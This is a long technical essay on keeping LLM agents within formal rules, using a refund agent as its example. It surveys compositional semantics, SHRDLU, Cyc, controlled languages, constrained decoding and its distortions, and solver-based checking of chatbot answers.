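| is approved | λx. approved(x) | takes a thing and returns true if someone approved it |

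The Greek letter λ marks the input of a function, ∧ means "and", and ∀x means "for every x". The parse determines the order in which the functions combine. "Above $50" belongs to "refund", so it takes the meaning of "refund" as its input P:

$$\lambda x.\; \text{refund}(x) \land \text{amount}(x) > 50$$

"Every" takes this property as its own P. The result still lacks a second property, Q:

$$\lambda Q.\; \forall x\,\big((\text{refund}(x) \land \text{amount}(x) > 50) \rightarrow Q(x)\big)$$

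"Is approved" fills the gap:

$$\forall x\,\big((\text{refund}(x) \land \text{amount}(x) > 50) \rightarrow \text{approved}(x)\big)$$

This extends the refund agent's approval rule from one refund to all refunds, so a single unapproved $120 refund in the records makes it false.

The entries work in any sentence the grammar allows. To handle "no refund above $50 is approved", an engineer only has to add an entry for "no", which is the same as the one for "every" except that it puts "not" in front of Q(x). Within its grammar, the system is therefore predictable even on sentences nobody has tried, a property that is hard to establish for an LLM by testing.

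Composition does not settle which formula the speaker had in mind, though. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". The two sentences have the same grammar, but the natural readings differ:

$$\exists y\,\forall x\,\big(\text{Swede}(x) \rightarrow \text{king}(y,x)\big)$$

$$\forall x\,\big(\text{Swede}(x) \rightarrow \exists y\;\text{mother}(y,x)\big)$$

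Here ∃y means "there is a y". In the first formula all Swedes have the same king, while in the second each Swede may have a different mother. A grammar that allows both orders produces two formulas for each sentence, and people use what they know about monarchies and families to choose between them.

### A world of toy blocks

Winograd's *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971) describes SHRDLU, the best-known program to join all these stages. It conversed in typed English about a simulated robot hand and some toy blocks on a table. When the user typed "pick up a big red block", the program first moved away the green block on top of it. When the user typed "grasp the pyramid", it replied that it did not understand which of the three pyramids the user meant.

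SHRDLU could resolve many ambiguities because it had a complete description of its tiny world. The command "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two parses. Either the pyramid is already on the block and should go into the box, or the block is in the box and the pyramid should go on top of it. The program checked the scene, found no blue pyramid on a block, and chose the second parse. If the scene did not help, it could ask the user. It once offered a choice between two meanings of "on top of", directly on the surface or anywhere above.

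SHRDLU also had clear limits. It could not interpret the word "steeple" until the user defined it as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, after which it built one. It could not handle hypothetical statements. Winograd demonstrated the program with a dialogue of 44 inputs, which doesn't show how often it would have interpreted a new user's sentences correctly.

Winograd explained why language outside such a world is much harder. In his example, city councillors refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated revolution". Most readers take "they" to mean the councillors in the first case and the women in the second. A program translating this into French would have to make the same choice, because French has different words for a masculine and a feminine "they". Grammar and a dictionary would not be enough, and the program would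 also need to know something about councillors and revolutionaries.

### Restricting English or covering more of it

Controlled languages allow only one reading of each sentence. Attempto Controlled English, which researchers at the University of Zurich have developed since the 1990s, looks like ordinary English but translates each permitted sentence into exactly one logical formula. In "a customer inserts a card with a code", the words "with a code" always modify the verb "inserts", as if the customer used the code to insert the card. A writer who means that the code is on the card has to write "a card that carries a code".

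The rules of a controlled language cover every sentence in that language, but only a small part of what people normally write. This may suit a company's policy team, which can learn the rules, but customers won't learn them to request a refund. Controlled English also looks like ordinary English, so an untrained manager can misread a rule and approve a formula that means something else. A more obviously artificial notation avoids this risk.

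The alternative is to write a grammar for as much of English as possible. Linguists at Stanford began the English Resource Grammar, one of the largest hand-written grammars, in the early 1990s. In 2004 Timothy Baldwin, Emily Bender and colleagues tested it on written sentences from the British National Corpus, a large collection of ordinary English. The grammar's dictionary contained every word in only 32% of the sentences. The grammar found at least one parse for 57% of those, and the results included a correct parse for 83% of the sentences it parsed. This works out to a correct parse for about 15% of the whole sample. After decades of expert work, later versions guess the grammatical type of unknown words and find some parse for more than 80% of ordinary text.

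### Why parsers turned to probabilities

A correct parse is useful only if the program can pick it out from the others. Expanding the grammar makes this harder, because each construction added to cover one sentence also creates unintended parses for other sentences.

"Refund the customer with the coupon" has two parses, since the coupon may identify the customer or be the means of payment. "Refund the customer with the coupon from the shop in March" has 14, because each added phrase can attach to the verb or to one of several nouns before it. If $n$ such phrases follow the object of the verb, the number of parses is

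$$\frac{1}{n+2}\binom{2n+2}{n+1}$$

This gives 2, 5 and 14 for one, two and three phrases, and 58,786 for ten. Few sentences have ten such phrases, but real sentences also contain other ambiguities, which multiply the number of possible readings.

A fixed rule for deciding which word a prepositional phrase modifies is hard to write. The rule "attach the phrase to the nearest noun" works for "refund the customer with the complaint" but fails for "refund the customer with a voucher" when the voucher is the form of the refund. The two sentences have the same structure, so the right choice depends on the nouns. An engineer could list vouchers, cards and cash as exceptions, but sometimes the phrase does describe a customer who has a voucher, and every other verb and preposition would need its own list.

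Counting how words were used in text took less work than writing exceptions to rules. Donald Hindle and Mats Rooth reported in 1993 that always attaching a prepositional phrase to the noun rather than the verb was right in about two thirds of their test cases. They counted how often each preposition occurred with each verb and noun in 13 million words of news text, and choosing the stronger association was right in about 80% of cases. Other researchers estimated the probability of each grammar rule from sentences whose parses people had marked as correct. A parser could then multiply the probabilities of the rules in each parse and choose the parse with the highest product. Even the hand-written English Resource Grammar now ranks its parses with a statistical model trained on human choices.

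A parser that always chooses the most probable parse is deterministic, but its choice is still a guess. If it guesses wrong about which customer should get the money, a hand-written grammar and a flawless inference engine cannot correct the error. To avoid guessing, a designer has to restrict the language, use a complete model of the situation as Winograd did, or keep asking the user what they meant.

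### Cyc and the cost of common sense

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to write down the background knowledge that examples like Winograd's require. His staff looked through texts for things that writers expected readers to know. When someone leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse, but if "roof" replaces "head", they know that it refers to the barn. The staff would record that horses have heads and barns have roofs, and then generalise each fact as far as they could, for instance to "animals have heads". A single rule about the biological classification of species replaced roughly a hundred million statements such as "no moose is a mouse".

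Even so, the Cyc project kept growing. Lenat's 1995 article *CYC* reports 100 person-years of work, about 100,000 concepts and about a million hand-written axioms. By 2023, Lenat and Marcus put the totals at 2,000 person-years and tens of millions of assertions. Liu's critical history, *Cyc*, gives 30 million rules and a cost of $200 million, or less than $7 a rule. Upkeep also limited the pace. Staff checked every axiom by hand, and when one contradicted older entries, they had to work out the context in which each held. Larger teams generally produced less in total because they lost coherence.

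Cyc's designers wanted a logic that could express anything people say, including what one government hopes another believes. Reasoning in such a logic is extremely slow, so Cyc uses more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, each fast on one kind of problem, such as working out whether one place lies inside another. A general theorem prover was meant to be the last resort, but it timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and the team switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper. Doing without a general prover makes sense for answering questions, but it would be a serious weakness in a governor, because Cyc's failure to find a violation does not prove that there isn't one.

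Most of Cyc's premises are also true only by default. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how the system flagged a possible case of insider dealing after an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other. It applied the rule that people who sit together know each other. This rule is usually right, so it gives an investigator a reasonable lead, but not proof. Lenat and Marcus accept that valid reasoning from such rules can reach false conclusions, especially over many steps. Critics' argument that small errors compound in LLMs therefore applies to Cyc too. Cyc reduces the problem by collecting arguments for and against each answer and preferring the more specific ones.

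One of the few tests of Cyc against other systems was a chemistry exam in the early 2000s. The company Vulcan gave three teams, one from Lenat's company Cycorp, four months to encode 70 pages of a textbook, and then set 100 new questions. Engineers translated the questions into logic by hand, so the test did not cover reading English. All three systems scored above 40% with most of the graders, which was close to the average for human candidates. Cycorp's system finished a close third, although its knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than the others'. Some of its explanations ran to more than 16 pages. Each team spent around $10,000 per textbook page.

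Liu concludes that there is still no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc. This is a fair criticism because Lenat was aiming for general intelligence, but a rule-based refund agent does not need it. Cyc's persistent weakness in English matters more for such an agent. Lenat and Marcus concede that its language understanding was often not good enough and clearly below that of 2023's chatbots. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) adds that few researchers outside Cycorp adopted Cyc's approach, possibly because the system was closed.

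Lenat, who led Cyc for four decades, and Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, propose combining Cyc with LLMs. Cyc could check an LLM's claims, derive new conclusions from them and explain its reasoning, or generate common-sense statements for training. The LLM could translate English into Cyc's formal language, CycL. They tried this with GPT-3 on a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The output looked plausible, but the formula omitted "you" and represented the date as touching the object. Lenat and Marcus still thought that Cyc might find it easier to repair such drafts than to translate English from scratch. They give no success rate for any of these combinations.

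### Rules that an LLM writes

LLMs have become far better translators since GPT-3, which has revived interest in rule-based systems. The LLM now writes the rules, a job that took Cyc's staff decades. William Tunstall-Pedoe, writing as williamtp, makes the broadest case for this approach in his essay *Breaking Through AI's Trust Ceiling*. He has a commercial interest, since his company, UnlikelyAI, sells such systems and holds patents on them.

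Tunstall-Pedoe criticizes the common practice of giving an LLM deterministic tools, such as a calculator or a database. The calculator adds correctly, but the LLM still controls when it is used, which numbers are entered and what happens to the result. He would reverse this arrangement. A neural network translates a document, such as an insurance policy, into a "Policy Tree" of explicit conditions. People and programs check the tree once, and a deterministic program then applies it to every claim. The checking takes too much work to repeat for each question, but it is worthwhile if one policy applies to tens of thousands of claims.

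This argument is strong for rules that stay the same from one question to the next, but weaker for the facts of each case. Tunstall-Pedoe acknowledges that neural networks may still have to translate the customer's question and judge individual conditions in the tree, such as whether damage was accidental. These judgments can be wrong, although the record lists each one separately, so someone can challenge it. He says that every LLM his company tested made errors when judging claims directly, but he gives no accuracy figures for the LLMs or the trees. His larger plan, a "Universal Language" able to express anything people can say, is unfinished.

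Dávila Quintero's *Decompiling Language Models into Logic Programs* uses LLMs to write logic programs, which are lists of facts and if-then rules that an inference engine can run. In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 4 received four examples of emails that someone had read or skipped, each described by four two-valued attributes, such as long or short. It proposed a rule to skip long emails and read short ones. The rule is readable and fits all the examples, but the examples leave 12 of the 16 possible kinds of email undecided, so 4,096 complete sets of decisions fit them equally well. A logic engine can apply the rule exactly, but this doesn't show that it is the right rule.

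In another demonstration, DeepSeek V3 wrote test cases for an Australian tax law in Logical English, a controlled language. The syntax was nearly correct, but the version that could run contained additional facts, including that bitcoin is a cryptocurrency. A human reader would hardly notice if this fact were missing, but an inference engine cannot proceed without it. Dávila Quintero warns that the generated facts cannot be trusted to cover everything, and he did not measure their accuracy. In an earlier experiment, Gemini listed common ways of asking the same question and added them to the system's dictionary. This seems a sensible use of an LLM, because the system accepts more sentences before any customer uses it, and people can review the additions.

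A domain-specific language (DSL) is narrower still. It is a small formal language for one purpose, such as SQL for querying databases. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026) recommends having an LLM translate requests into such a language and a parser or compiler check the result. Its main example is a language for testing distributed systems, in which several computers share data. A test does not compile if it gives an instruction before naming the client that should carry it out, and the LLM can use the error message to correct its draft. The method works best while the language is small enough for the LLM to learn from a few examples, and someone has to design and maintain the language. The article bases its recommendation on experience rather than measurements.

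The parser checks only the form of a rule. In a small language for refunds, it would reject "refunds over manager require 50" but accept "refunds over 500 require approval", even if the company had said 50. A person can spot that mistake more easily in a short, readable rule than in a page of program code.

### When a narrow domain is enough

Poor coverage of English matters less if users only want to ask about one subject. Vice's *How NASA's Forgotten Search Engine for Moon Rocks Boosted AI* describes LUNAR, a system from the early 1970s that answered geologists' questions about the chemistry of Apollo rock samples, such as the average concentration of aluminium in glass. Its developers excluded questions that called for judgment, such as whether the moon has a hot core. William Woods, who led the work, reported that LUNAR handled 78% of 111 requests at a 1971 conference, and that it would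 have handled about 90% without clerical errors such as faulty dictionary entries. That may well be good enough for experts who can rephrase a question when the system rejects it.

Many business rules are similarly narrow. A refund policy might need only a few dozen concepts, and one employee can read all of its rules and update them when the refund limit changes. The domain also supplies much of the background needed to interpret a message, since "they" in a complaint about a late parcel has few possible meanings. Some tasks are so narrow, however, that they need no language system. A web form with fields for the order number and the amount avoids both parsing and ambiguity. The difficulty returns when customers write freely, complain about three orders at once or mention a fact that the policy does not cover. A rule-based system can at least pass messages it cannot parse to a person, which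 is safer than acting on a misreading but expensive if it happens in half of all cases.

A rule-based system can parse its input successfully and still be consistently wrong if its rules are wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in the mid-2010s, looked for welfare overpayments. It took each person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the income they had reported every two weeks. The calculation was deterministic and easy to explain. It suited people with steady wages but produced false debts for many who had worked for only part of the year. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts.

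## Forcing generated text to obey a rule

Constrained decoding applies formal rules only to what an LLM writes. At each step of generation, software blocks every token that would break a rule, and the model chooses among the rest according to its probabilities. The LLM can still read almost any input, whereas a system built entirely from rules can handle only the English its grammar covers.

### Masking, one token at a time

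Suppose a refund agent has to finish with a line that the payment system can read, such as `{"amount": 30}`, and the amount must be a whole number from 0 to 50. All the texts that satisfy this rule make up a formal language. An engineer can describe it with a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed set of states that moves from one state to another as it reads each character. Generation then runs in a loop:

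1. The software runs the automaton on the text so far and notes its state.
2. It lists the tokens that can still lead to a valid text from that state.
3. It sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity.
4. Softmax gives those tokens a probability of exactly zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one.
5. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. It allows the token that ends the reply only when the text is complete.

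Engineers use the term "masking" for blocking tokens. If the model begins the amount with a 3, any digit or the closing brace may follow. After a 5, only a 0 or the brace may follow. After an 8, only the brace may follow, because every two-digit number that starts with 8 is above 50.

A token often covers several characters, so "80" may be a single token, and the software has to check the whole vocabulary against the current state. Many tools do most of this checking in advance. Tokens also don't line up neatly with a grammar's symbols, so a poorly designed mask can force the model to build text from token sequences it would rarely produce. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that this mismatch can significantly lower accuracy.

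An automaton can require a phrase, ban one or fix how often it appears, but it cannot match brackets nested to any depth. Program code and database queries need this matching, so for these an engineer writes a grammar and uses an incremental parser instead of an automaton. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes a parser that takes the grammar and the unfinished text and returns the permitted next tokens. The method needs the model's probabilities, which OpenAI did not give its customers at the time. OpenAI and other providers now run the masking on their own servers.

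### What a mask guarantees

If the software is correct, every completed output belongs to the formal language. This logical guarantee holds however badly the model performs.

The guarantee does not cover outputs that are cut off before they finish. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, point out that the common tools check only whether a valid ending of any length exists. A model can therefore keep opening brackets, each one permitted, until it hits the length limit. When Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open models with masking, 92.2% of the outputs were valid. Outputs cut off at the limit would explain at least some of the invalid ones.

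Dang and colleagues guarantee valid output within a token limit for rules that a finite automaton can check, provided that some valid text fits within the limit. Their program works backwards from the last permitted token to find the states from which the automaton can finish in one token, two tokens, and so on. It then blocks any token that would leave too few tokens to finish.

A mask also can't check facts or meaning. The line `{"amount": 50}` is valid even if the company owes $30, and a mask that bans "$80" in an email still permits "eighty dollars". In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked small models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then blocked both words and left ten alternatives such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Qwen3.5-4B still gave the right verdict in 85.8% of cases, compared with 94.6% without the block. Nguyen and colleagues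 consider this promising for content filters, because the model can still express its answer without the banned words. But the result also suggests that banning words may not stop a model from making a promise the company wants to prevent.

### How masking distorts the model's choices

Masking can also change which of the valid texts the model writes. Suppose the refund agent is about to exceed the limit by writing 80 as two tokens, 8 and 0. The mask allows the 8, because $8 is a valid amount, and then blocks the 0. The agent refunds $8, which the customer didn't ask for and the model wouldn't have written without the mask.

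The mask checked that a valid ending existed after the 8, but not whether the model was likely to write it. A smaller example shows how much this matters. The first token is A with a probability of 0.9 or B with a probability of 0.1. A valid ending follows A with a probability of only 0.01, whereas everything the model writes after B is valid. Out of 1,000 texts without a mask, 900 would start with A, and 9 of those would be valid. The other 100 would start with B and all be valid. Among the valid texts, the share that starts with A is therefore

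$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 1} = \frac{0.009}{0.109} \approx 8\%$$

Masking still produces A 90% of the time. Both tokens can lead to a valid text, so masking blocks neither at the first step. After A, it forces the model into an ending that the model would otherwise almost never generate.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with Mixtral-8x7B in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. When they asked the model for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, about 90% of its outputs did. They then added a grammar that accepted only 00000 and every five-digit binary string starting with 1. With the grammar enforced, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1, because the model started with 0 about half the time, and after that the grammar allowed only 00000.

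To avoid the distortion, the software would have to weight each token by what can follow it:

$$P(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far, valid}) \;\propto\; P(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far}) \times P(\text{valid} \mid \text{text so far, token})$$

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The last factor is the probability that the model would produce a valid text if it continued without constraints from here on. Masking replaces this probability with 1 whenever it is above zero. Computing it exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is infeasible for an LLM, so the remedies estimate it or correct for it in some other way.

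### Ways to correct the distortion

Rejection sampling avoids the problem by generating whole texts without a mask and discarding the invalid ones. The remaining texts occur in exactly the right proportions. In the example with A and B, this takes about nine attempts per valid text, but under a strict rule almost every attempt fails.

Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, adjusts its probabilities using its earlier masked outputs. The first time it writes A, it records that the mask removed 99% of the probability that followed, and lowers A's weight from 0.9 to 0.009. From the second text on, A comes up about 8% of the time. Park and colleagues prove that the method converges on the right distribution, but longer texts have far more branches to explore, and according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

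Guy Van den Broeck's group at the University of California, Los Angeles estimates the missing factor with a second, much simpler model. *Symbolic Control and Alignment by Reasoning about Large Language Models* (Van den Broeck, 2025) explains the group's system, Ctrl-G, which uses a hidden Markov model trained to imitate the LLM. A hidden Markov model generates text by moving at random between hidden states, and a program can compute exactly how likely that text is to satisfy an automaton. The computation time grows in proportion to the number of tokens still to come, the number of transitions in the automaton, and the square of the number of hidden states. A bad imitation of the LLM makes the weights less accurate but doesn't affect the guarantee, because a token that rules out every valid ending still gets a probability of zero.

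Sequential Monte Carlo generates many texts in parallel, called particles, and keeps the promising ones. Suppose 900 of 1,000 particles start with A and 100 start with B. When the mask removes 99% of the probability after A, the weight of each A particle falls to 0.01, while each B particle keeps a weight of 1. The A particles then have a total weight of 9 and the B particles 100. The program draws the next 1,000 particles in proportion to these weights, so about 8% of them start with A. This correction requires enough particles, because with only ten there is a 35% chance that all start with A, and reweighting cannot then recover B. Dang and colleagues therefore use a hidden Markov model to choose better tokens in the first place. In their tests on function calls, keyword-based sentences and database queries, they needed far fewer particles than ordinary masking did.

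Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, a more recent paper from the Los Angeles group, found a cheaper way to estimate the factor. The parser already tracks where the text stands in the grammar. The researchers generated 1,000 texts without a mask and trained a small predictor, named SHIM, to estimate from the parser's state and the next token whether a text would turn out valid. They compared methods on 14 grammars for formulas over binary numbers, using the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B. The distance in this table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when a method reproduces the model's own preferences among valid texts exactly:

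| Method | Average distance | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |

SHIM removes most of the distortion while adding almost no time. On the same scale, with natural logarithms, the example with A and B would score about 1.8, so masking distorts the output much less on these grammars than that example suggests. The results were less clear on four database queries, where the logistic regression came closer than masking on three but did worse on the fourth, the only one that joined two tables. ASAp took 84 minutes to produce a single text with the full query grammar.

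*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the LLM with the mask on and rewards it for good complete outputs. The LLM thus learns to avoid openings that the grammar would force into bad endings.

All these methods except *GrammarRL* aim to reproduce the model's preferences among the valid texts, but it's possible that none of these is good. In the refund example, the methods would probably replace the $8 with another amount up to $50, although the right response to an $80 request is to ask a manager. A better fix is to add a valid output such as `{"needs_approval": true}` to the grammar.

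### Do formats make models reason worse?

In 2024 Zhi Rui Tam and colleagues reported that LLMs solved fewer reasoning problems when they had to answer in a format such as JSON, the notation with braces in the refund example. The company dottxt, which makes a constrained decoding tool, replied that the comparison was unfair. The two sides were partly arguing about different things, because asking for a format in the prompt is different from enforcing it with a mask.

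Lee and colleagues measured them separately on mathematics, science and logic problems, with four formats. These are the averages for six open models that answered without a separate phase of reasoning:

| Condition | Valid format | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | – | 61.5% |
| Prompt asks for the format | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Prompt asks for it and a mask enforces it | 92.2% | 55.7% |

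Most of the loss comes from asking for a format in the prompt. The mask adds a further loss of 1.6 percentage points, so even correcting its distortion perfectly could recover little in tasks like these. Three newer commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost nothing on average when the prompt asked for a format.

The mask can still greatly reduce accuracy in particular cases. GPT-5.4 nano solved about 86% of the mathematics problems when the prompt asked for XML, another structured format, but only about 30% when OpenAI's server also enforced it. The model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. Its predecessor did not have this problem with the same prompt and mask. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the newer model only for enforced JSON.

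Nguyen and colleagues defend masking with a proof. Take any valid text $y$, and let $Z_t$ be the share of the probability that the mask leaves in place at step $t$ on the way to $y$. Then

$$P_{\text{masked}}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{Z_1 \times Z_2 \times \dots \times Z_T}$$

Each $Z_t$ is at most 1, so masking never lowers the probability of a valid text, including the correct answer if it is valid.

This result is consistent with the distortion because the two results compare masking with different baselines. In the example, masking raises the probability of a valid text that starts with A from 0.009 to 0.9 and leaves the probability of one that starts with B at 0.1. If the correct answer starts with B, masking does no harm compared with a single unmasked attempt. However, retrying until the output is valid would have raised the probability of a text that starts with B to 0.92.

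The proof holds the prompt and the reasoning before the answer fixed, and it counts an answer in the wrong format as wrong. The second condition explains some of the largest gains in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on 11 open models. On school mathematics in JSON, Gemma2-9B went from 0% to 86.7% with the mask, mainly because only 0.2% of its outputs were readable without it. Lee and colleagues gave credit for correct answers even in broken JSON, which is partly why they found a small loss instead of a gain. Nguyen and colleagues' measure is more relevant to a company whose payment program rejects broken JSON.

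The studies agree that a model should finish reasoning before it starts on the format. When Lee and colleagues let the open models answer freely and then convert the answer in a second pass, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in 2. The second pass roughly doubles the number of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues let the model reason freely and applied the mask only to the final answer, which added fewer than 15 tokens. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) likewise attributes the losses to making models write in the format before they have worked out the answer, and finds that models with spare capacity are hardly affected.

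Masks helped most when they carried information about the answer as well as its format. One of Nguyen and colleagues' tasks was to join the last letters of four names. In one case, the model listed the letters correctly as a, a, d and y but then answered "aaday". With a mask that allowed exactly four letters, it answered "aady". Across the whole task, Llama3-8B's accuracy stayed at 53.6% when the mask only enforced JSON for the final answer, and rose to 71.0% when it also enforced the four-letter rule.

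### Rules about types and numbers

An ordinary grammar can't express some useful rules. In program code, for example, every value has a type, such as number or text, and a compiler rejects code that passes a number to a function that requires text. In 2025, Niels Mündler and colleagues described a mask for such rules in the programming language TypeScript.

The mask used by Mündler and colleagues has to account for how the code might continue. Suppose the function `notify` expects text, the variable `amount` is a number, and the model has written `notify(amount`. The types don't match yet, but the mask shouldn't block `amount`, because the model may continue with `.toString()`, which turns the number into text. The software therefore searches for a series of operations that leads from the current type to the required one, and blocks a token only if it finds none. Mündler and colleagues reported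 that this cut compilation errors by more than half and produced more programs that worked. However, a program with correct types can still do the wrong thing, such as refunding $80 to the wrong customer.

The mask also has to match the real compiler. A mask that is too permissive lets errors through, and one that is too strict blocks correct programs. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) studies such mismatches and finds that a well-matched mask helps Gemma-2-2B more than the larger model Qwen-2.5-32B. Larger models presumably make fewer of the errors that a mask prevents.

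Rules with arithmetic call for a solver. Hè and Apostolaki, in *Just-in-Time Logic Enforcement*, put an SMT solver inside the generation loop of a small language model. Their system, LeJIT, reconstructs the traffic in a data centre millisecond by millisecond from coarser measurements. In their example, 100 units of traffic arrived over five intervals and the equipment reported congestion. Three rules apply:

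- Each value lies between 0 and 60, the capacity of the line.
- The five values add up to 100.
- If there was congestion, at least one value is 30 or more.

Without the solver, the model wrote 20, 15, 25, 70 and 8, which exceeds the capacity once and adds up to 138 instead of 100. With LeJIT, the solver intervenes after the first three values. These add up to 60, which leaves 40 for the last two, one of which must be at least 30. The fourth value must therefore lie between 0 and 10 or between 30 and 40. Because the model writes numbers digit by digit, LeJIT translates these ranges into permitted digits. The first digit can be 2, for instance, only if the number ends there. The model generated 39, which left 1 as the only possible last value.

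Hè and Apostolaki trained the model, a version of GPT-2, on data-centre measurements from Meta and tested it on about 30,000 cases with 55 rules:

| Method | Rule violations | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 18.2% | 1.2 hours |
| Rejection sampling | 0% | more than 2 days |
| LeJIT with 4 hand-written rules | 7.3% | 5.1 hours |
| LeJIT with all 55 rules | 0% | 5.0 hours |

LeJIT took about 0.6 seconds per case, four times as long as the model alone. This delay would hardly matter for a refund but would add up over a long conversation. The guarantee covers only the rules given to the solver. In the row with four rules, the solver enforced those four perfectly, but the violation rate for the full set of 55 was still 7.3%. Another program had extracted the 55 rules from data, so a rule could reflect a coincidence in that data and be broken by later traffic.

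The rules made the values more accurate as well as consistent. With all 55 rules, the general-purpose model roughly matched Zoom2Net, a system built for this task, although it was worse at placing bursts of traffic at the right moment. LeJIT was also more accurate than rejection sampling. This is surprising because LeJIT's step-by-step masking distorts the model's output distribution, while rejection sampling preserves it. Evidently, at least for a model this weak, staying close to that distribution did not produce the most accurate values.

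### Valid output with missing content

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype in which an LLM turned the log of an industrial shift into a JSON summary for the next crew and for compliance staff. Every output was valid JSON and would have passed a format check, but none contained all the required sections with actual content. Some sections lacked their fields and others held empty lists, so a crew could have concluded that nothing was pending when the model had left the tasks out.

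The engineers checked each output field and found that more than half, such as times and severity levels, were already in the log. Ordinary software now copies these fields and uses the model only for narrow questions, such as which section an entry belongs in. If the model also returns a value for a copied field, the software ignores that value and records the discrepancy. This raised the share of complete summaries from 0% to 47% on 15 synthetic logs.

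The remaining failures all came from shifts in which the operator had logged no system conditions. The engineers changed the software so that, when a section is empty, it records what it checked and that it found nothing. The share rose to 73% and then to 100%. A mask that required at least one entry in every section could also have reached 100%, but it would have forced the model to invent events for shifts with nothing to report.

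## Checking answers with a logic solver

A mask can keep an agent from writing an invalid amount, but it can't determine whether "we can pay your $80 refund now" is true, because that depends on the company's rules and records. A checker can check this after the agent finishes its answer and before the customer sees it. An LLM translates the answer into formulas, and a solver works out whether they follow from the rules and facts.

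### Proving a claim by ruling out its opposite

The solver looks for a situation in which the rules and facts are true and the claim is false. If there is none, this proves that the claim follows from the rules and facts. If there is one, the solver returns it as a counterexample.

For the refund rule, this takes a third variable, *payable*, which is true if the company may pay the refund now:

$$\text{payable} \;\leftrightarrow\; (\text{amount} \le 50 \,\lor\, \text{approved})$$

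The double arrow means "exactly when" and ∨ means "or". A plain prohibition, such as "no payment above $50 without approval", would not be enough, because a solver could not use it to prove that any refund is payable, even one of $30.

Suppose the agent claims that an $80 refund is payable. The solver searches once for a situation in which the claim is false and once for one in which it is true:

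| Facts about approval | Can the claim be false? | Can the claim be true? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager approved it | No | Yes | Proved |
| Nobody approved it | Yes | No | Disproved |
| No information | Yes, if nobody approved it | Yes, if someone did | Undecided |
| One record says yes, another says no | No | No | Contradictory facts |

When the approval is unknown, the two situations that the solver finds differ only in that fact, so an engineer can see which record the agent failed to look up. Contradictory facts are more dangerous because no situation satisfies them. A program that searched only for a situation in which the claim is false would find none and count this as a proof, and it would "prove" the opposite claim in the same way. A good checker therefore tests the rules and facts for consistency first.

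According to *CPUNeSy* (2026), Logic-LM, SatLM and LINC, all from 2023, established the pattern in which a language model translates and a solver reasons. In *LINC*, the LLM translates the premises and the conclusion into first-order logic, which can express "for every" and "there is", and a theorem prover does the deduction. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) describes how the three systems differ. LINC runs the prover on several translations and takes a majority vote. Logic-LM chooses among several solvers and sends their error messages back to the LLM for correction. SatLM turns each problem into a question of whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. All three translate the rules again for every problem, so nobody can check the translations in advance.

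### From a policy document to a verdict

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a version of this check, called Automated Reasoning checks, that translates the rules only once. It was released as a preview in December 2024 and became generally available in August 2025. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a later version by An, Bayless and colleagues gives more detail.

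A company uploads a policy document. The software splits it into passages, and an LLM writes variables and rules for each one. The software then merges variables with similar descriptions and combines all the rules into one policy model. Employees can read the rules in structured English, correct them and try them on test questions. The solver can also generate test cases, which help employees find rules that are formally consistent but wrong.

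When the chatbot answers a question, three LLMs independently translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. By default, the check continues only if the solver finds that all three translations have the same meaning. The solver then compares the premises and conclusion with the policy model. The main verdicts correspond to the rows of the table above: "Valid", "Invalid", "Satisfiable" for undecided claims, and "Impossible" when the premises contradict the policy. There are separate verdicts for text that the LLMs can't translate or that is too complex.

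AWS's *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks* demonstrates this with an airline that accepts spelling corrections to names only by email, within 24 hours of purchase. A customer asks whether they can correct their name at the airport, and the chatbot says yes. The check returns "Invalid", the rule that the answer breaks, and the change that would make it valid: sending the request by email.

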